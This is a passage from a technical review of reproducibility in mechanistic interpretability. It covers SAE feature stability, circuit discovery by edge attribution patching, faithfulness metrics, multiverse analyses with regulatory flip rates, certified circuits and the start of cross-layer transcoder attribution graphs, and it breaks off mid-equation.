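Gerasimov and colleagues come closest to a fair comparison of these methods. On one layer of GPT-2, they plotted explained variance against the share of unstable features for several SAE types, for pooling, and for a loss that gives more weight to directions in which activations vary little. Increasing that weight reduced instability but greatly lowered explained variance. ReLU and HierarchicalTopK SAEs also lost some explained variance, while pooling kept nearly all of it. The comparison left out most of the methods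 in the table, and the pooled SAEs used several training runs.

Pooling also needs a stricter test, in which two laboratories each train their own source SAEs, build separate pools and compare the final dictionaries. The laboratories could disagree about features near the selection cut-off. They could also keep different directions from a group of similar ones, because the order in which they process the runs decides which they keep.

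A fair comparison should include a plain L1 SAE with few dead features. This type was the most repeatable in Gerasimov's GPT-2 tests and was usually more repeatable than frequency groups on Qwen, so a new method needs to match its repeatability while achieving better reconstruction.

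## How prompts and analytic choices change a discovered circuit

Researchers can look for a circuit without an SAE by using attention heads and MLP layers as its parts, which don't change once the language model has finished training. The SAE's random seed then can't make two circuits differ, and it is easy to check whether they contain the same connections. But the circuits still depend on the prompts and on settings that competent researchers choose differently.

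### From a pair of prompts to a circuit

The search for a circuit starts with a graph of the whole model. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) uses the attention heads and MLP layers as nodes, with an edge wherever one node's output feeds into a later node. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 12 MLP layers but 32,491 edges, because each node takes input from every node in earlier layers and each head has three inputs.

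The researcher then picks a task and writes pairs of prompts. The most studied task is indirect object identification (IOI). A clean prompt might be "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary". In the corrupted version, a third name replaces the second "John", so little in the prompt favors "Mary" over "John". The usual metric is the logit difference, the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John".

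To measure one edge, the researcher runs the model on both prompts, then runs the clean prompt again with that edge carrying its value from the corrupted run. Researchers call this patching. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, define the effect score of an edge e as the resulting change in the metric. For one pair of prompts it is

$$S(e,x,x_{corr}) = Y(x, M_e(x_{corr})) - Y(x, M_e(x))$$

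where x is the clean prompt, M_e is the value that the edge carries on a given prompt, and Y is the metric. If patching lowers the logit difference from 3 to 2.2, the score is −0.8.

Exact scoring is slow. By Méloux's count it takes two forward passes for each edge and each pair of prompts, or about 65 million passes for GPT-2 small and 1,000 pairs. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, avoid most of this cost with edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates the score of every edge from two forward passes and one backward pass per pair. For an edge from node u to node v, the estimate is

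$$S \approx (z'_u - z_u)^\top\, \nabla_v Y(x)$$

Here z_u and z′_u are u's outputs on the clean and corrupted prompts, and the gradient measures how fast the metric changes with v's input. The method assumes that this rate stays constant between the clean and corrupted values.

That assumption can fail badly. Suppose the metric equals the edge's value up to 1 and then stays flat, and patching moves the value from 2 to 0. The true effect is −1, but the gradient at 2 is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of zero. Hanna's team therefore averages the gradient over m points between the two prompts, a variant called EAP-IG (for "integrated gradients"):

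$$S \approx (z'_u - z_u)^\top\, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v Y\!\left(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\right)$$

where z and z′ are the embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts. With m = 5, the team's choice, the gradient in the example is 1 at two of the five points and 0 at the other three. The score is then −0.8, much closer to the truth.

The estimates are still rough. In a small model that completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found that EAP scores accounted for only 27% of the variation in exact scores. Hanna and colleagues found correlations above 0.8 between EAP-IG and exact scores on six tasks in GPT-2 small, although EAP-IG did not rank the edges better overall.

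Next, the researcher averages each edge's score over all the prompt pairs and keeps the edges whose averages are furthest from zero. An edge that helps on half of the prompts and does equal harm on the others averages out to nothing and drops out. The last step removes any node left without an incoming or outgoing edge. To test the resulting circuit, the researcher gives every edge outside it the corrupted value and calculates

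$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m_C - b'}{b - b'}$$

where m_C is the metric with only the circuit intact, and b and b′ are the full model's metrics on the clean and corrupted prompts. Hanna's team looked for circuits with 1% to 2% of the edges and a faithfulness of at least 85%.

### How small score changes produce a different graph

Suppose five edges have average scores of 0.80, 0.42, 0.40, 0.39 and 0.38, and the researcher keeps the three highest. With another sample of prompts, the scores are 0.79, 0.39, 0.38, 0.41 and 0.40. No score has changed by more than 0.03, but the circuit now contains the first, fourth and fifth edges instead of the first three. The two circuits share one of the five edges, for a Jaccard index of 0.2.

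Removing unconnected nodes can magnify such changes, because losing one edge may cut off everything that depends on it. Hanna's team saw an extreme case on subject–verb agreement, where the model must continue "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb. EAP selected many heads that had no incoming edges, so at target sizes of 100 and 200 edges, removing unconnected nodes deleted the entire circuit. The other scoring methods avoided this by scoring the edge from the input to the first MLP layer highly.

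### The faithfulness score depends on the test

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, raised the concern about analytic choices by retesting circuits that other researchers had already published. They list six choices behind any such test:

- how finely to divide the model, for instance into heads or single neurons
- whether to intervene on nodes, edges or whole paths
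- what value to substitute
- whether to treat token positions separately
- whether to damage a clean run or repair a corrupted one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it

They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same six choices.

Kevin Wang's team found a circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) by hand in GPT-2 small. Their original test replaced nodes outside the circuit with their average values over other prompts, and gave a faithfulness of 87%. Replacing edges instead of nodes gave much higher scores. Using values from single corrupted prompts instead of averages lowered the scores, as did intervening at every token position. Some combinations gave scores above 100% or below zero. The test that best matched the original hypothesis replaced edges at specific token positions. Its median score was well above 100%, meaning that the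 circuit typically produced a larger gap between the scores of the right and wrong names than the full model did.

Another team's figures also differ from the originals. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) represents the same circuit as 1,041 edges and reports a logit difference of 3.24, which is 79% of the full model's 4.11.

Even the order of averaging and dividing can change a circuit's faithfulness score. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 1.5. Averaging first gives 2.25/2.5, or 90%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 150%, which average to 112.5%. Wang's team averaged first, and Miller and colleagues found that the other order gave substantially higher scores for the IOI circuit.

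The choice of substitute value can even change which circuit is correct. Miller's team tested this on a tiny transformer that computes what proportion of the characters so far are "x". The model was compiled from a known program, so the purpose of every edge is known. One edge carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every prompt of the same length. Replacing its value with one from another prompt therefore changes nothing, which excludes the edge from the circuit, while replacing it with zero destroys the position information, which includes it. An earlier study had judged three search algorithms against the circuit defined by zero replacement, although all three used or approximated values from other prompts. When Miller's team used the same type of replacement for the algorithms and the correct circuit, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

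Two laboratories that find different circuits may therefore have answered different questions. Miller's team explains that replacing values with zeros tests both how GPT-2 predicts that a name should come next and how it selects which name, while replacing them with averages tests only how it selects the name. But this doesn't justify every difference between circuits, since some choices, such as the order of averaging, don't correspond to any question about how the model works.

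Scores also varied widely from prompt to prompt. Scores for the middle half of the IOI prompts could span up to 50 percentage points, and a few scores reached tens of thousands of percent. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) argues that the extreme values come mostly from the division in the faithfulness formula. If the metric changes by 0.001 in the full model and by 0.021 in the circuit, faithfulness is 2,100%, even though the two changes differ by only 0.02. In the paper's tests, the worst scores came from prompts where the full model's change was close to zero, and the plain difference between circuit and model tended to be smaller on those prompts. A huge percentage on one prompt is therefore poor evidence that the circuit is wrong, though the more ordinary spread that Miller's team found is harder to dismiss.

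### Resampling the prompts

Méloux and colleagues measured how much an edge's score varies between prompts. They calculated exact scores for every edge of GPT-2 small on IOI and on a "greater-than" task, in which the model completes a range of years with a later year. The standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. When the scores were approximated with EAP, it often exceeded the mean, so the approximation adds a good deal of noise to the existing variation.

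Averaging over prompts removes much of this variation. If the standard deviation of an edge's score is half the mean, the average over 1,000 prompts has a standard error of about 1.6% of the mean, or about 3.2% if the standard deviation equals the mean. That is precise enough to identify the strongest edges, but the scores of many edges near the cut-off may differ by less than that.

To see the effect on whole circuits, the team ran EAP-IG on 100 resampled versions of each dataset. Each version draws prompts at random from the original and may include the same prompt more than once. This method, called the bootstrap, is a standard way to estimate sampling error. The team also tried paraphrased prompts and new datasets of the same type. The table gives the mean Jaccard index between pairs of circuits.

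| Task and model | Resampled prompts | New datasets | Paraphrased prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| IOI, Llama 3.2 1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| IOI, Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Greater-than, Llama 3.2 1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-than, Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Subject–verb, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| Subject–verb, Llama 3.2 1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
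| Subject–verb, Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
| Average | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

An index of 0.56 means that two circuits of 200 edges would share about 144. The average may overstate the method's consistency, because it includes a perfect score for GPT-2 on subject–verb agreement. In a separate comparison of settings, nearly every GPT-2 circuit for that task had just one edge, which probably explains the score. Without it, the average for resampled prompts is 0.50.

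Resampling the same prompts changed the circuits more than collecting new ones did, which is odd because a new dataset brings sampling error too. Méloux's team suggests that individual edges fluctuate with sampling noise while the general mechanism is more stable when the wording changes. But for IOI in Llama 3.2 1B, the circuits from resampled prompts gave a different answer from the full model on 66% of prompts, compared with 15% for the circuits from new datasets. Sampling noise alone is unlikely to produce a gap that large, so something else probably differed between these experiments.

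Low overlaps are less worrying when the circuits also have high error, because a circuit that disagrees with the model on two thirds of prompts is a poor explanation whether or not it is stable. GPT-2's IOI circuits are a better guide. They disagreed with the model on only 11% of prompts after resampling, with an overlap of 0.67, and on 3% with new datasets, with an overlap of 0.88.

Méloux and colleagues then kept the data fixed and changed the settings. On the greater-than task in Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, they switched EAP-IG from summing scores to taking their median, and from substituting average values to substituting values from single corrupted prompts. The circuits found before and after these changes had an overlap of 0.086. On IOI, two ways of calculating the gradient produced circuits with an overlap of 0.071.

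The first pair of circuits had only 10 and 28 edges and shared 3, and the second pair had only 6 and 9 edges and shared 1. Even if the larger circuit in the first pair had contained all of the smaller one, the index would have been only 0.36. On subject–verb agreement, every setting produced a circuit that had an overlap of at least 0.53 with the most typical circuit. So changing the settings can replace almost the whole circuit, but it doesn't always do so.

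The discovered circuits also overlap far more than chance would predict. Varying many settings at once on GPT-2's greater-than task produced 330 circuits, which together used only 464 of the 32,491 edges. The most common edge, from the second-to-last MLP layer to the output, appeared in 92% of circuits, but about half of the 464 appeared in fewer than 10%. A researcher could be fairly confident about a handful of edges and much less confident about the rest.

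The discovered circuit can also depend on how the input is corrupted. Some researchers add random noise to the prompt's embeddings instead of changing a word. In GPT-2, the edges that Méloux's team found depended on the strength of the noise, and the overlap between circuits varied most at a strength of about 0.2. No strength is obviously correct, and researchers can't assume that a circuit found at one strength would have the same edges at another.

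### Rewording the prompts

Circuits vary between prompts partly because the model may process differently worded prompts in different ways. Wu's team found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject–verb prompts in GPT-2 small. The sentence templates fell into two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, while circuits from different groups shared almost no edges.

An average over both groups depends on the proportion of prompts from each. Suppose one set of edges scores 1 on the first group and 0 on the second, and another set scores the reverse. If 70% of the prompts belong to the first group, the averages are 0.7 and 0.3, and a small circuit will contain only the first set. If the proportions are reversed, it will contain only the second. Averaging may also explain why paraphrasing had so little effect in Méloux's experiments. If each dataset contained a similar mix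 of wordings, the averages would stay much the same even if individual prompts used very different circuits.

In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern on IOI with a method that needs no corrupted prompts. The method identifies which earlier components caused each head to attend where it did. GPT-2's circuits split cleanly by whether the giver or the recipient was named first. Pythia 160M's circuits depended more on surface wording, such as whether the sentence began with "While" or "Then". A prompt set that is well balanced for one model may therefore be badly balanced for another.

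In GPT-2, the same attention head copies the answer to the output for both name orders, but different signals direct its attention. When the recipient's name comes second, four earlier heads mark it as the second item in a pair. When the name comes first, the head relies instead on more general cues about parallel structure. A language model wrote these descriptions of the signals, and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive.

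Comparing only the heads would have missed much of this difference. That may explain why *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) reports more agreement, with two styles of prompt sharing an average of 73% of the relevant attention heads. Hanna's team also found that circuits for different tasks shared at least a quarter of their nodes but often only 5% to 15% of their edges.

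Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be out of reach because nobody can list every way of phrasing it. The worry is reasonable, but it goes beyond their experiments, which used a few simple tasks in small models. A limited number of circuits might still cover most phrasings. The practical risk is easier to demonstrate. In one case, the team used a circuit found on one prompt to push the model towards plural verbs on another, and the model became more likely to choose singular verbs instead.

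### Fifteen thousand ways to run one analysis

Each of these experiments changed only some of the choices. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) varied seven of them in combination, using GPT-2 small on the IOI task. The seven were the discovery objective, the substitute value, the type of corrupted prompt, the evaluation metric, the size threshold, the prompt wording and the random seed, which here determines which prompts the analysis samples. Every option came from a published implementation. Mahale registered the plan before the main run and wrote two abstracts in advance, one for each possible outcome.

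The plan had 18,480 combinations, but one of the seven discovery objectives crashed every time on a calculation inside the software library that Miller's team had released. Mahale did not repair the library because it was part of what the study was testing. Of the remaining 15,840 combinations, only 7,561 produced a circuit. In the other 52.3%, no circuit met the size threshold.

The losses depended heavily on the metric. Almost every combination survived with comprehensiveness, which broadly measures how much performance drops without the circuit, but 63% to 78% failed with each of the other three metrics. Comprehensiveness therefore accounts for 52% of the surviving combinations instead of the planned 25%, which doubles its intended weight in the overall results.

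The median pair of circuits shared 4% of its edges, about as low as the overlap Hanna's team found between circuits for different tasks. This low overlap mostly reflects differences in size. Mahale's circuits had between 10 and 10,000 edges, and 60% of them had either 10 or 10,000. A 10-edge circuit inside a 10,000-edge circuit has a Jaccard index of only 0.001. In about 47% of pairs, the sizes differ so much that the overlap could not exceed 4% even if one circuit contained the other. The median overlap among circuits of the same size would measure disagreement about edges much better.

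*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) argues that circuits with few edges in common may still do the same job. In Mahale's grid, however, knowing which prompts one circuit got right barely helped predict which ones another would get right.

### From a circuit to a regulatory statement

Mahale mainly asked whether two analysts would tell a regulator the same thing. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to file technical documentation, including "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms", and gives people affected by certain automated decisions a right to an explanation. These provisions don't mention circuits, and a provider could file other evidence. But if a provider files a circuit, a second analyst with the same model and software should reach a compatible conclusion.

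To test this, Mahale wrote a fixed program that turns each circuit into a short statement for the person overseeing the system. The statement gives the part of the model that does most of the work (early, middle or late layers) and the size of the circuit (sparse, moderate or distributed). The flip rate is the chance that two combinations picked at random disagree:

$$F = 1 - \sum_c \frac{n_c}{N}\cdot\frac{n_c-1}{N-1}$$

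where N is the number of combinations and n_c is the number that give statement c. If two analysts say "early" and one says "late", two of the three pairs disagree and F is 67%.

The flip rate was 73.2%, far above the 20% threshold Mahale had set in advance for a serious problem. The most common statement, from 41% of the combinations, was that early layers perform the task in a distributed way. The second most common, from 28%, was that late layers perform it with a sparse circuit.

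Fixing any one choice for all analysts would not solve the problem:

| Choice held fixed | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| None | 73.2% |
| Evaluation metric | 59.4% |
| Substitute value | 70.1% |
| Discovery objective | 70.2% |
| Size threshold | 70.7% |
| Type of corrupted prompt | 70.9% |
| Prompt wording | 72.3% |
| Seed | 73.1% |

Wording and seed may matter more than their small measured effects suggest. Each row fixes one choice while all the others vary, so larger effects can hide a moderate one. The grid also included only two wordings.

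Circuit size matters more than any of the seven choices, though it is a result of the threshold rule rather than a setting. When Mahale removed size from the statement and compared only circuits with the same number of edges, the flip rate fell from 73% to 27.1%. Most of the flips therefore come from analysts getting circuits of different sizes, but disagreement about which layers are responsible remains above the 20% mark.

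The 27% is an average over circuit sizes with very different flip rates. All circuits with 5,000 or more edges gave the same statement, probably because a circuit that large touches nearly every part of the model. At each size from 10 to 2,000 edges, the flip rate with the original statements was between 34% and 58%. Researchers usually want circuits in this range. For example, Hanna's target of 1% to 2% of the edges is about 325 to 650 edges in GPT-2 small. At 500 edges, 43% of pairs disagreed.

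Mahale also compared the results with random sets of edges. Across all sizes, the random sets looked more stable than the real circuits, with a flip rate of 67.7%. At equal sizes, the real circuits were more stable, with a flip rate of 27.5% compared with 42.3% for the random sets, so the discovered circuits carry information. That advantage comes from circuits of up to 200 edges. Between 500 and 2,000 edges, the random sets were more consistent, but only because edges drawn from across the model nearly always lead to the same statement.

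Mahale proposes a criterion for when such evidence is fit to file. The provider lists every defensible combination of choices, publishes the program that turns circuits into statements, and finds the share π* of combinations that give the most common statement. The evidence passes at tolerance α if

$$\pi^* \ge 1-\alpha$$

The IOI circuits scored 0.41, but even the loosest tolerance Mahale considered, 20%, requires 0.80. A much simpler statement also failed, scoring 0.73, although it was written for someone affected by a decision and had only two possible versions.

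This rule is practical because a regulator could apply it without deciding which analytic choice is right. But a provider could inflate π* by listing many similar combinations that favour one statement, or by making the statement so vague that every circuit supports it. A regulator would therefore have to control both the list and the wording. Even if all the combinations supported the statement, it could still be false, because they could all share the same flaw.

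The exact percentages come from one small model and one task, so they may not carry over to others. When the paper appeared in August 2026, Mahale had registered a smaller grid for Pythia 160M but had not yet run it. Franco found that the wording of IOI prompts affects Pythia's circuits more than GPT-2's, which is a reason to expect some differences in Pythia's results.

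## Whether different circuits describe one mechanism

Two circuits can have no edges in common and still describe the same computation. This can happen when two edges carry the same signal and the model needs only one of them to answer correctly. A search that removes edges one at a time will drop whichever it tests first and keep the other, so reversing the order gives a different circuit. The Jaccard index between the two circuits is zero, but they differ only in which interchangeable edge was kept, much as two dictionaries can span the same subspace with different features. If most disagreements between circuits are of this kind, the low overlaps that Méloux and Mahale found matter much less.

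### Copying common and rare words

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests this idea by changing the vocabulary of the prompts while keeping the task fixed. Each prompt has five random words, a target word, ten filler words and then the first five words again. The model should continue with the target. In four of the conditions, all the words in a prompt come from a single frequency band, based on how often they occur in the models' training text. A fifth condition mixes the bands. The team used ACDC, an automated search that removes an edge if doing so changes the model's output by less than a set threshold. Running it on three samples of prompts per condition in each of five Pythia models gave 75 circuits.

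The circuits looked slightly specialised. In Pythia 1.4B, overlap averaged 0.385 between circuits from the same band and 0.366 between circuits from different bands. The gap was statistically reliable in all five models but tiny compared with the disagreement between repeated searches on one band.

The circuits also worked on one another's prompts. In Pythia 1.4B, they averaged 88% accuracy on their own band and 86% on the others. Edges found in all five conditions recovered only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy, but edges found in at least three recovered nearly all of it. The team calls this phantom specialisation, meaning that the circuits differ in structure without a matching difference in what they compute.

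One of the paper's main results is good evidence that whole circuits transfer, but weaker evidence about edges unique to one band. The paper reports that "band-specific" edges help other bands 81% to 97% as much as their own. But the gains from adding these edges equal the whole gap between the shared core and the full circuit, so the added edges seem to include many that two, three or four conditions share.

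### Would the tests notice a real difference?

To check, the team trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. One cue meant the model had to copy a token from the prompt, and another meant it had to answer from a memorised table. Six models learned both rules and demonstrably used attention heads for the first and MLP layers for the second. Their circuits for the two rules overlapped by only 0.21, and the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. The method can therefore detect a stark difference between mechanisms.

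Subtler differences are harder to rule out. In Pythia 1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92% on the more common words, while circuits from the more common bands scored only 72% on the rarer words, so they are not full substitutes. The team attributes this asymmetry to circuit size, since the rare-word circuits were larger. A second task, subject–verb agreement, supports that explanation, because rare-word circuits weren't consistently larger there and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models.

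The remaining advantage on a circuit's own band also depends on how the researchers switch edges off. It was 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points when they replaced the edges' values with values from corrupted prompts, and it disappeared when they used zeros. But zeros left the three largest models with almost no accuracy to compare. With average values, the advantage in those models was 5 to 7 points, but it varied too much to be statistically significant. A small amount of real specialisation is still possible.

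In another test, the team copied the model's internal state at the last token from one prompt into another. In all but the smallest model, the output switched to the first prompt's target at least 94% of the time, whether or not the two prompts came from the same band. This worked best at a late layer, such as the 11th of 12 or the 23rd of 24. By then the state probably already contains the answer, so the test shows that the model stores answers in the same form for rare and common words, but reveals little about how the model found them.

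### Keeping edges or whole components

Researchers often test a circuit at source level, which means keeping every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit. If the search found one of a head's 50 outgoing edges, a source-level test keeps all 50, while an edge-level test keeps only that one.

In Pythia 1.4B, the core shared by all five conditions scored about 12% at edge level but 97% at source level. A source-level test can therefore make incomplete circuits look faithful, because it restores edges that they lack. Two circuits may both pass such a test because of the same restored edges, which neither search selected.

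### Circuits that make different mistakes

Mahale replies directly to phantom specialisation. If the circuits in his grid were interchangeable, he argues, they should get the same prompts right. He measures this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here p_o is the share of prompts on which two circuits are both right or both wrong, and p_e is the share expected if their mistakes were unrelated. Two circuits that are each right 95% of the time would agree on 90.5% of prompts by chance. Mahale's circuits agreed on 60.3%, but kappa was only 0.015, so they agreed barely more often than chance would predict.

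| | *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* | Mahale |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Copying, with a smaller test on subject–verb agreement | Indirect object identification |
| Models | Five Pythia models, 70M to 1.4B | GPT-2 small |
| What varied | Word frequency and the sample of prompts | Seven analytic choices |
| Circuit size | About 3% to 31% of edges | 0.03% to 31% of edges |
| Mean overlap | 0.37 to 0.80 | 0.14 |
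| Main functional test | Accuracy on other conditions | Agreement on individual prompts |

The two results are compatible. A third of Mahale's circuits have only ten edges, and these were right on about 51% of prompts, roughly the rate expected from guessing between the two names. Circuits that don't perform the task can't show whether working circuits share a mechanism. His largest circuits are a better test because they reached about 95% accuracy, and their kappa still stayed below 0.05.

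Even so, two working circuits could share the main computation but fail on different prompts because each lacks different minor edges, so high transfer and low kappa can occur together. The Pythia circuits may be an example. In the four larger models, they agreed on 78% to 93% of examples, but circuits with the same accuracies would agree on about 77% to 91% even if their mistakes were unrelated.

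Mahale's kappa may also be too low because of how he scored the circuits. Different seeds in his grid sample different prompts, and the paper doesn't report whether he scored all circuits on the same prompts. If he compared answers to different prompts, kappa would be near zero regardless of what the circuits compute.

Neither study tests whether working circuits found with different analytic choices are interchangeable. A researcher could test this by scoring the accurate circuits from Mahale's grid on the same prompts with the same substitute values, and checking whether each also works under the conditions that produced the others.

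### Three kinds of variance

Wu and colleagues argue that instability has three sources, which need different responses. The first is resampling variance, where a new sample of similar prompts gives a new circuit. They reduce it with a scoring method called CEAP (conductance-based edge attribution patching). Like EAP-IG, it moves the input from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in K steps, but it weights the gradients differently:

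$$\text{EAP-IG: }\frac{a_K-a_0}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k \qquad\qquad \text{CEAP: }\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k\,(a_{k+1}-a_k)$$

Here a_k is one entry of the edge's activation at step k, and g_k is how fast the metric changes with a_k. EAP-IG gives every step the same weight, while CEAP weights each step by how much the activation changed.

In an example adapted from the team's proof, edge A moves by 1/3, 1 and 1/3 over three steps, with gradients of 1, 0 and 1. CEAP correctly gives its effect as 2/3, but EAP-IG multiplies the total movement, 5/3, by the average gradient, 2/3, and gets about 1.11. Edge B moves by 1 at each step with a gradient of 1/3, so both methods correctly give it a score of 1. EAP-IG therefore ranks A above B, although B has the larger effect.

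The team proves that CEAP ranks edges correctly when their effects simply add up. The proof doesn't fully cover real networks, because their later layers mix those effects. On three tasks and four models, CEAP's circuits from different samples of 1,000 prompts overlapped about as much as EAP-IG's or more, but they were not consistently more faithful. Both methods used 200 steps, so the comparison doesn't show how much CEAP would help with the five steps that Hanna's team used.

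The second source is rephrasing variance, which better scoring can't remove if the model processes different sentences differently. In "The senators like to watch television shows and", the next verb has to agree with "senators", so the model must carry information forward across several words. In "The teachers the parent", the next verb has to agree with "parent", the last word, where the model makes its prediction. This difference alone may mean that the two prompts need different connections.

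The circuits for these two prompts overlapped by only 0.13. When Wu's team used the second prompt's circuit on the first prompt, it kept about 73% of the model's preference for the correct verb form. Using the first prompt's circuit on the second changed the preference from 0.12 to −0.22, in favour of the wrong form. This reversal, mentioned in the previous section, is a real failure of transfer, and nothing like it occurred in the word-frequency experiments. But the team chose this pair as an example, and low overlap between the other sentence templates could still be phantom specialisation. Testing every template's circuit on every other template would show whether it is.

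Sparse models, in which most weights are zero, might merge the circuits for different templates. In sparse models trained on Python code, overlap between the circuits for different templates rose as the number of nonzero weights fell, from 0.31 to 0.34 on one task and from 0.36 to 0.45 on another. Overlap between the circuits for different tasks rose too, so the models may simply have been reusing the same few parts for everything.

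The third source is sample-wise variance, where one circuit gets very different faithfulness scores on different prompts. It persists when each prompt gets its own circuit, so averaging over prompts is not the main cause. On one prompt, faithfulness was off by 0.27 with a 31-edge circuit and by about 80 with a larger one. Wu's team thinks this is mostly harmless, because the extreme scores come mainly from dividing by near-zero values, as described in the previous section.

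According to the team, such prompts do badly because the model's weak responses are spread over more edges than its strong ones, which come mostly from the most important edges. A circuit of the same size therefore captures a smaller share of a weak response. The team recommends adding up the changes over all prompts before dividing, which gives weak responses less influence. This is sensible for judging a circuit overall, but it could hide errors on prompts where two answers score almost equally. If the model scores the right answer only 0.02 above the wrong one, a circuit that is off by 0.05 can reverse their order.

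### A guarantee against changes in the data

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, try to guarantee that small changes to the data won't change the circuit. Their method deletes each example with probability p, runs any circuit search on what remains, and repeats this 1,000 times. The share of runs that select a component estimates its inclusion probability. If that probability is confidently above a threshold τ, the component goes into the circuit, and if it is confidently below 1 − τ, it stays out. Otherwise, the method abstains, which also leaves the component out.

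The guarantee covers up to r insertions, deletions or substitutions of examples, where

$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{\ln(1.5-\tau)}{\ln p}\right\rfloor$$

A changed example can matter only in runs where it survives deletion. For images, the team used p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95. One changed image survives in 40% of runs, so it can lower an inclusion probability of 0.95 to 0.55 at worst, which is still a majority. With two changed images, at least one survives in 64% of runs and the majority could flip, so the guarantee covers only one change.

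The paper describes the certified circuit as unchanged within this limit, but the proof shows only that each component's majority vote stays the same. A second laboratory whose data differed by one image could find an inclusion probability of 0.6 for a component that the first laboratory certified. Its analysis would then abstain on that component and leave it out of the circuit.

Higher deletion rates allow more changes. On GPT-2 small, the team reached guarantees of up to 59 changes with 100 prompts and a deletion rate of p = 0.99. Each run then keeps one prompt on average, and about 37% of runs would keep none, so the result depends heavily on what the search returns for an empty set. The limit of 59 covers a bootstrap sample, which replaces about 37 of the 100 prompts, but not a rewording of all 100.

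The certificate also does not cover most of the choices that Mahale varied. The underlying search fixes the metric, the corruption method, the substitute values and the target size. Two laboratories that choose different metrics could therefore each certify a different circuit.

Anani and colleagues also ran the procedure with 40 seeds on 100 ImageNet classes and found a mean overlap of 0.973 between the resulting circuits. The seeds seem to have changed only the random deletions, not the images, so the high overlap mainly shows that 1,000 repetitions are enough for a steady estimate. It isn't comparable with Méloux's lower overlaps, which came from changing the prompts.

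Certified circuits were also smaller, matching the accuracy of ordinary EAP-IG circuits on GPT-2's indirect object task with 58% fewer edges. On ImageNet, they scored 95%, compared with 83% for ordinary circuits and 78% for the full model. But the team tested each class's circuit only on images of that class, so a circuit that always answered "crocodile" would score 100% on crocodiles. On a set of deliberately difficult images, certified circuits scored 94% and the full model 7%, so the circuits were not reproducing the model's behaviour on those images.

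### Several explanations can pass the same tests

Even a perfectly stable procedure may pick one of several explanations that fit equally well. For example, a network that outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1 could check that at least one input is 1 and that both are not. It could also check for "first only" and "second only" and output 1 if either is true. Both algorithms give the right output for all four input combinations, so behaviour alone can't distinguish them.

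Researchers can look inside the network to rule out some candidates, but more than one may remain. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Maniu and colleagues listed every valid explanation of small networks trained on functions like this one. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, they found several circuits with zero error in one network, several interpretations of one circuit, and several algorithms that matched the network's internal states under intervention. The number of valid explanations grew rapidly with network size. Circuits therefore have their own identifiability problem, which more prompts or better estimates can't solve.

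A model may contain two different circuits for the same task, with one serving as a backup for the other. Different algorithms are harder to reconcile because they assign different meanings to the intermediate steps. Disabling the circuits separately and then together could help identify true backups, because the model should still perform the task when either one is disabled but not when both are.

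In the Pythia results, removing any one of the 75 circuits while keeping every other edge reduced accuracy on the copying task to below 0.5%. This rules out a complete backup, which would have kept the model working. The interchangeable parts must therefore be smaller pieces around a core that the model needs.

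## Replicating attribution graphs across laboratories

The nodes of an attribution graph are mostly learned features, unlike the attention heads and MLP layers in the last two sections. A second laboratory that trains its own features may therefore get different nodes, and it still has to choose prompts and cut-offs, as in a search based on edge patching. Anthropic published the method in March 2025 and other organisations rebuilt it within months, so it can be used to test how well results replicate between laboratories.

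### From a prompt to a graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, start by training a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the predicted MLP output at that layer and every later one. The prediction for layer ℓ is

$$\hat y^{\ell}=\sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell}W_{dec}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

where a^ℓ′ lists the strengths of the features at layer ℓ′. Training minimises the squared error over all layers plus a sparsity penalty.

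The team then replaces the MLPs with the CLT's predictions, which produces only a rough copy of the model. For an 18-layer research model, the copy made with the best CLT gave the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The team tested only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence.

To study one prompt, the researchers correct the copy until it matches the model exactly. At every layer and token, they add an error term equal to the MLP's true output minus the CLT's prediction. They also freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation denominators at their values from the original run. The input to each feature is then a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes. The edge from feature s to feature t is

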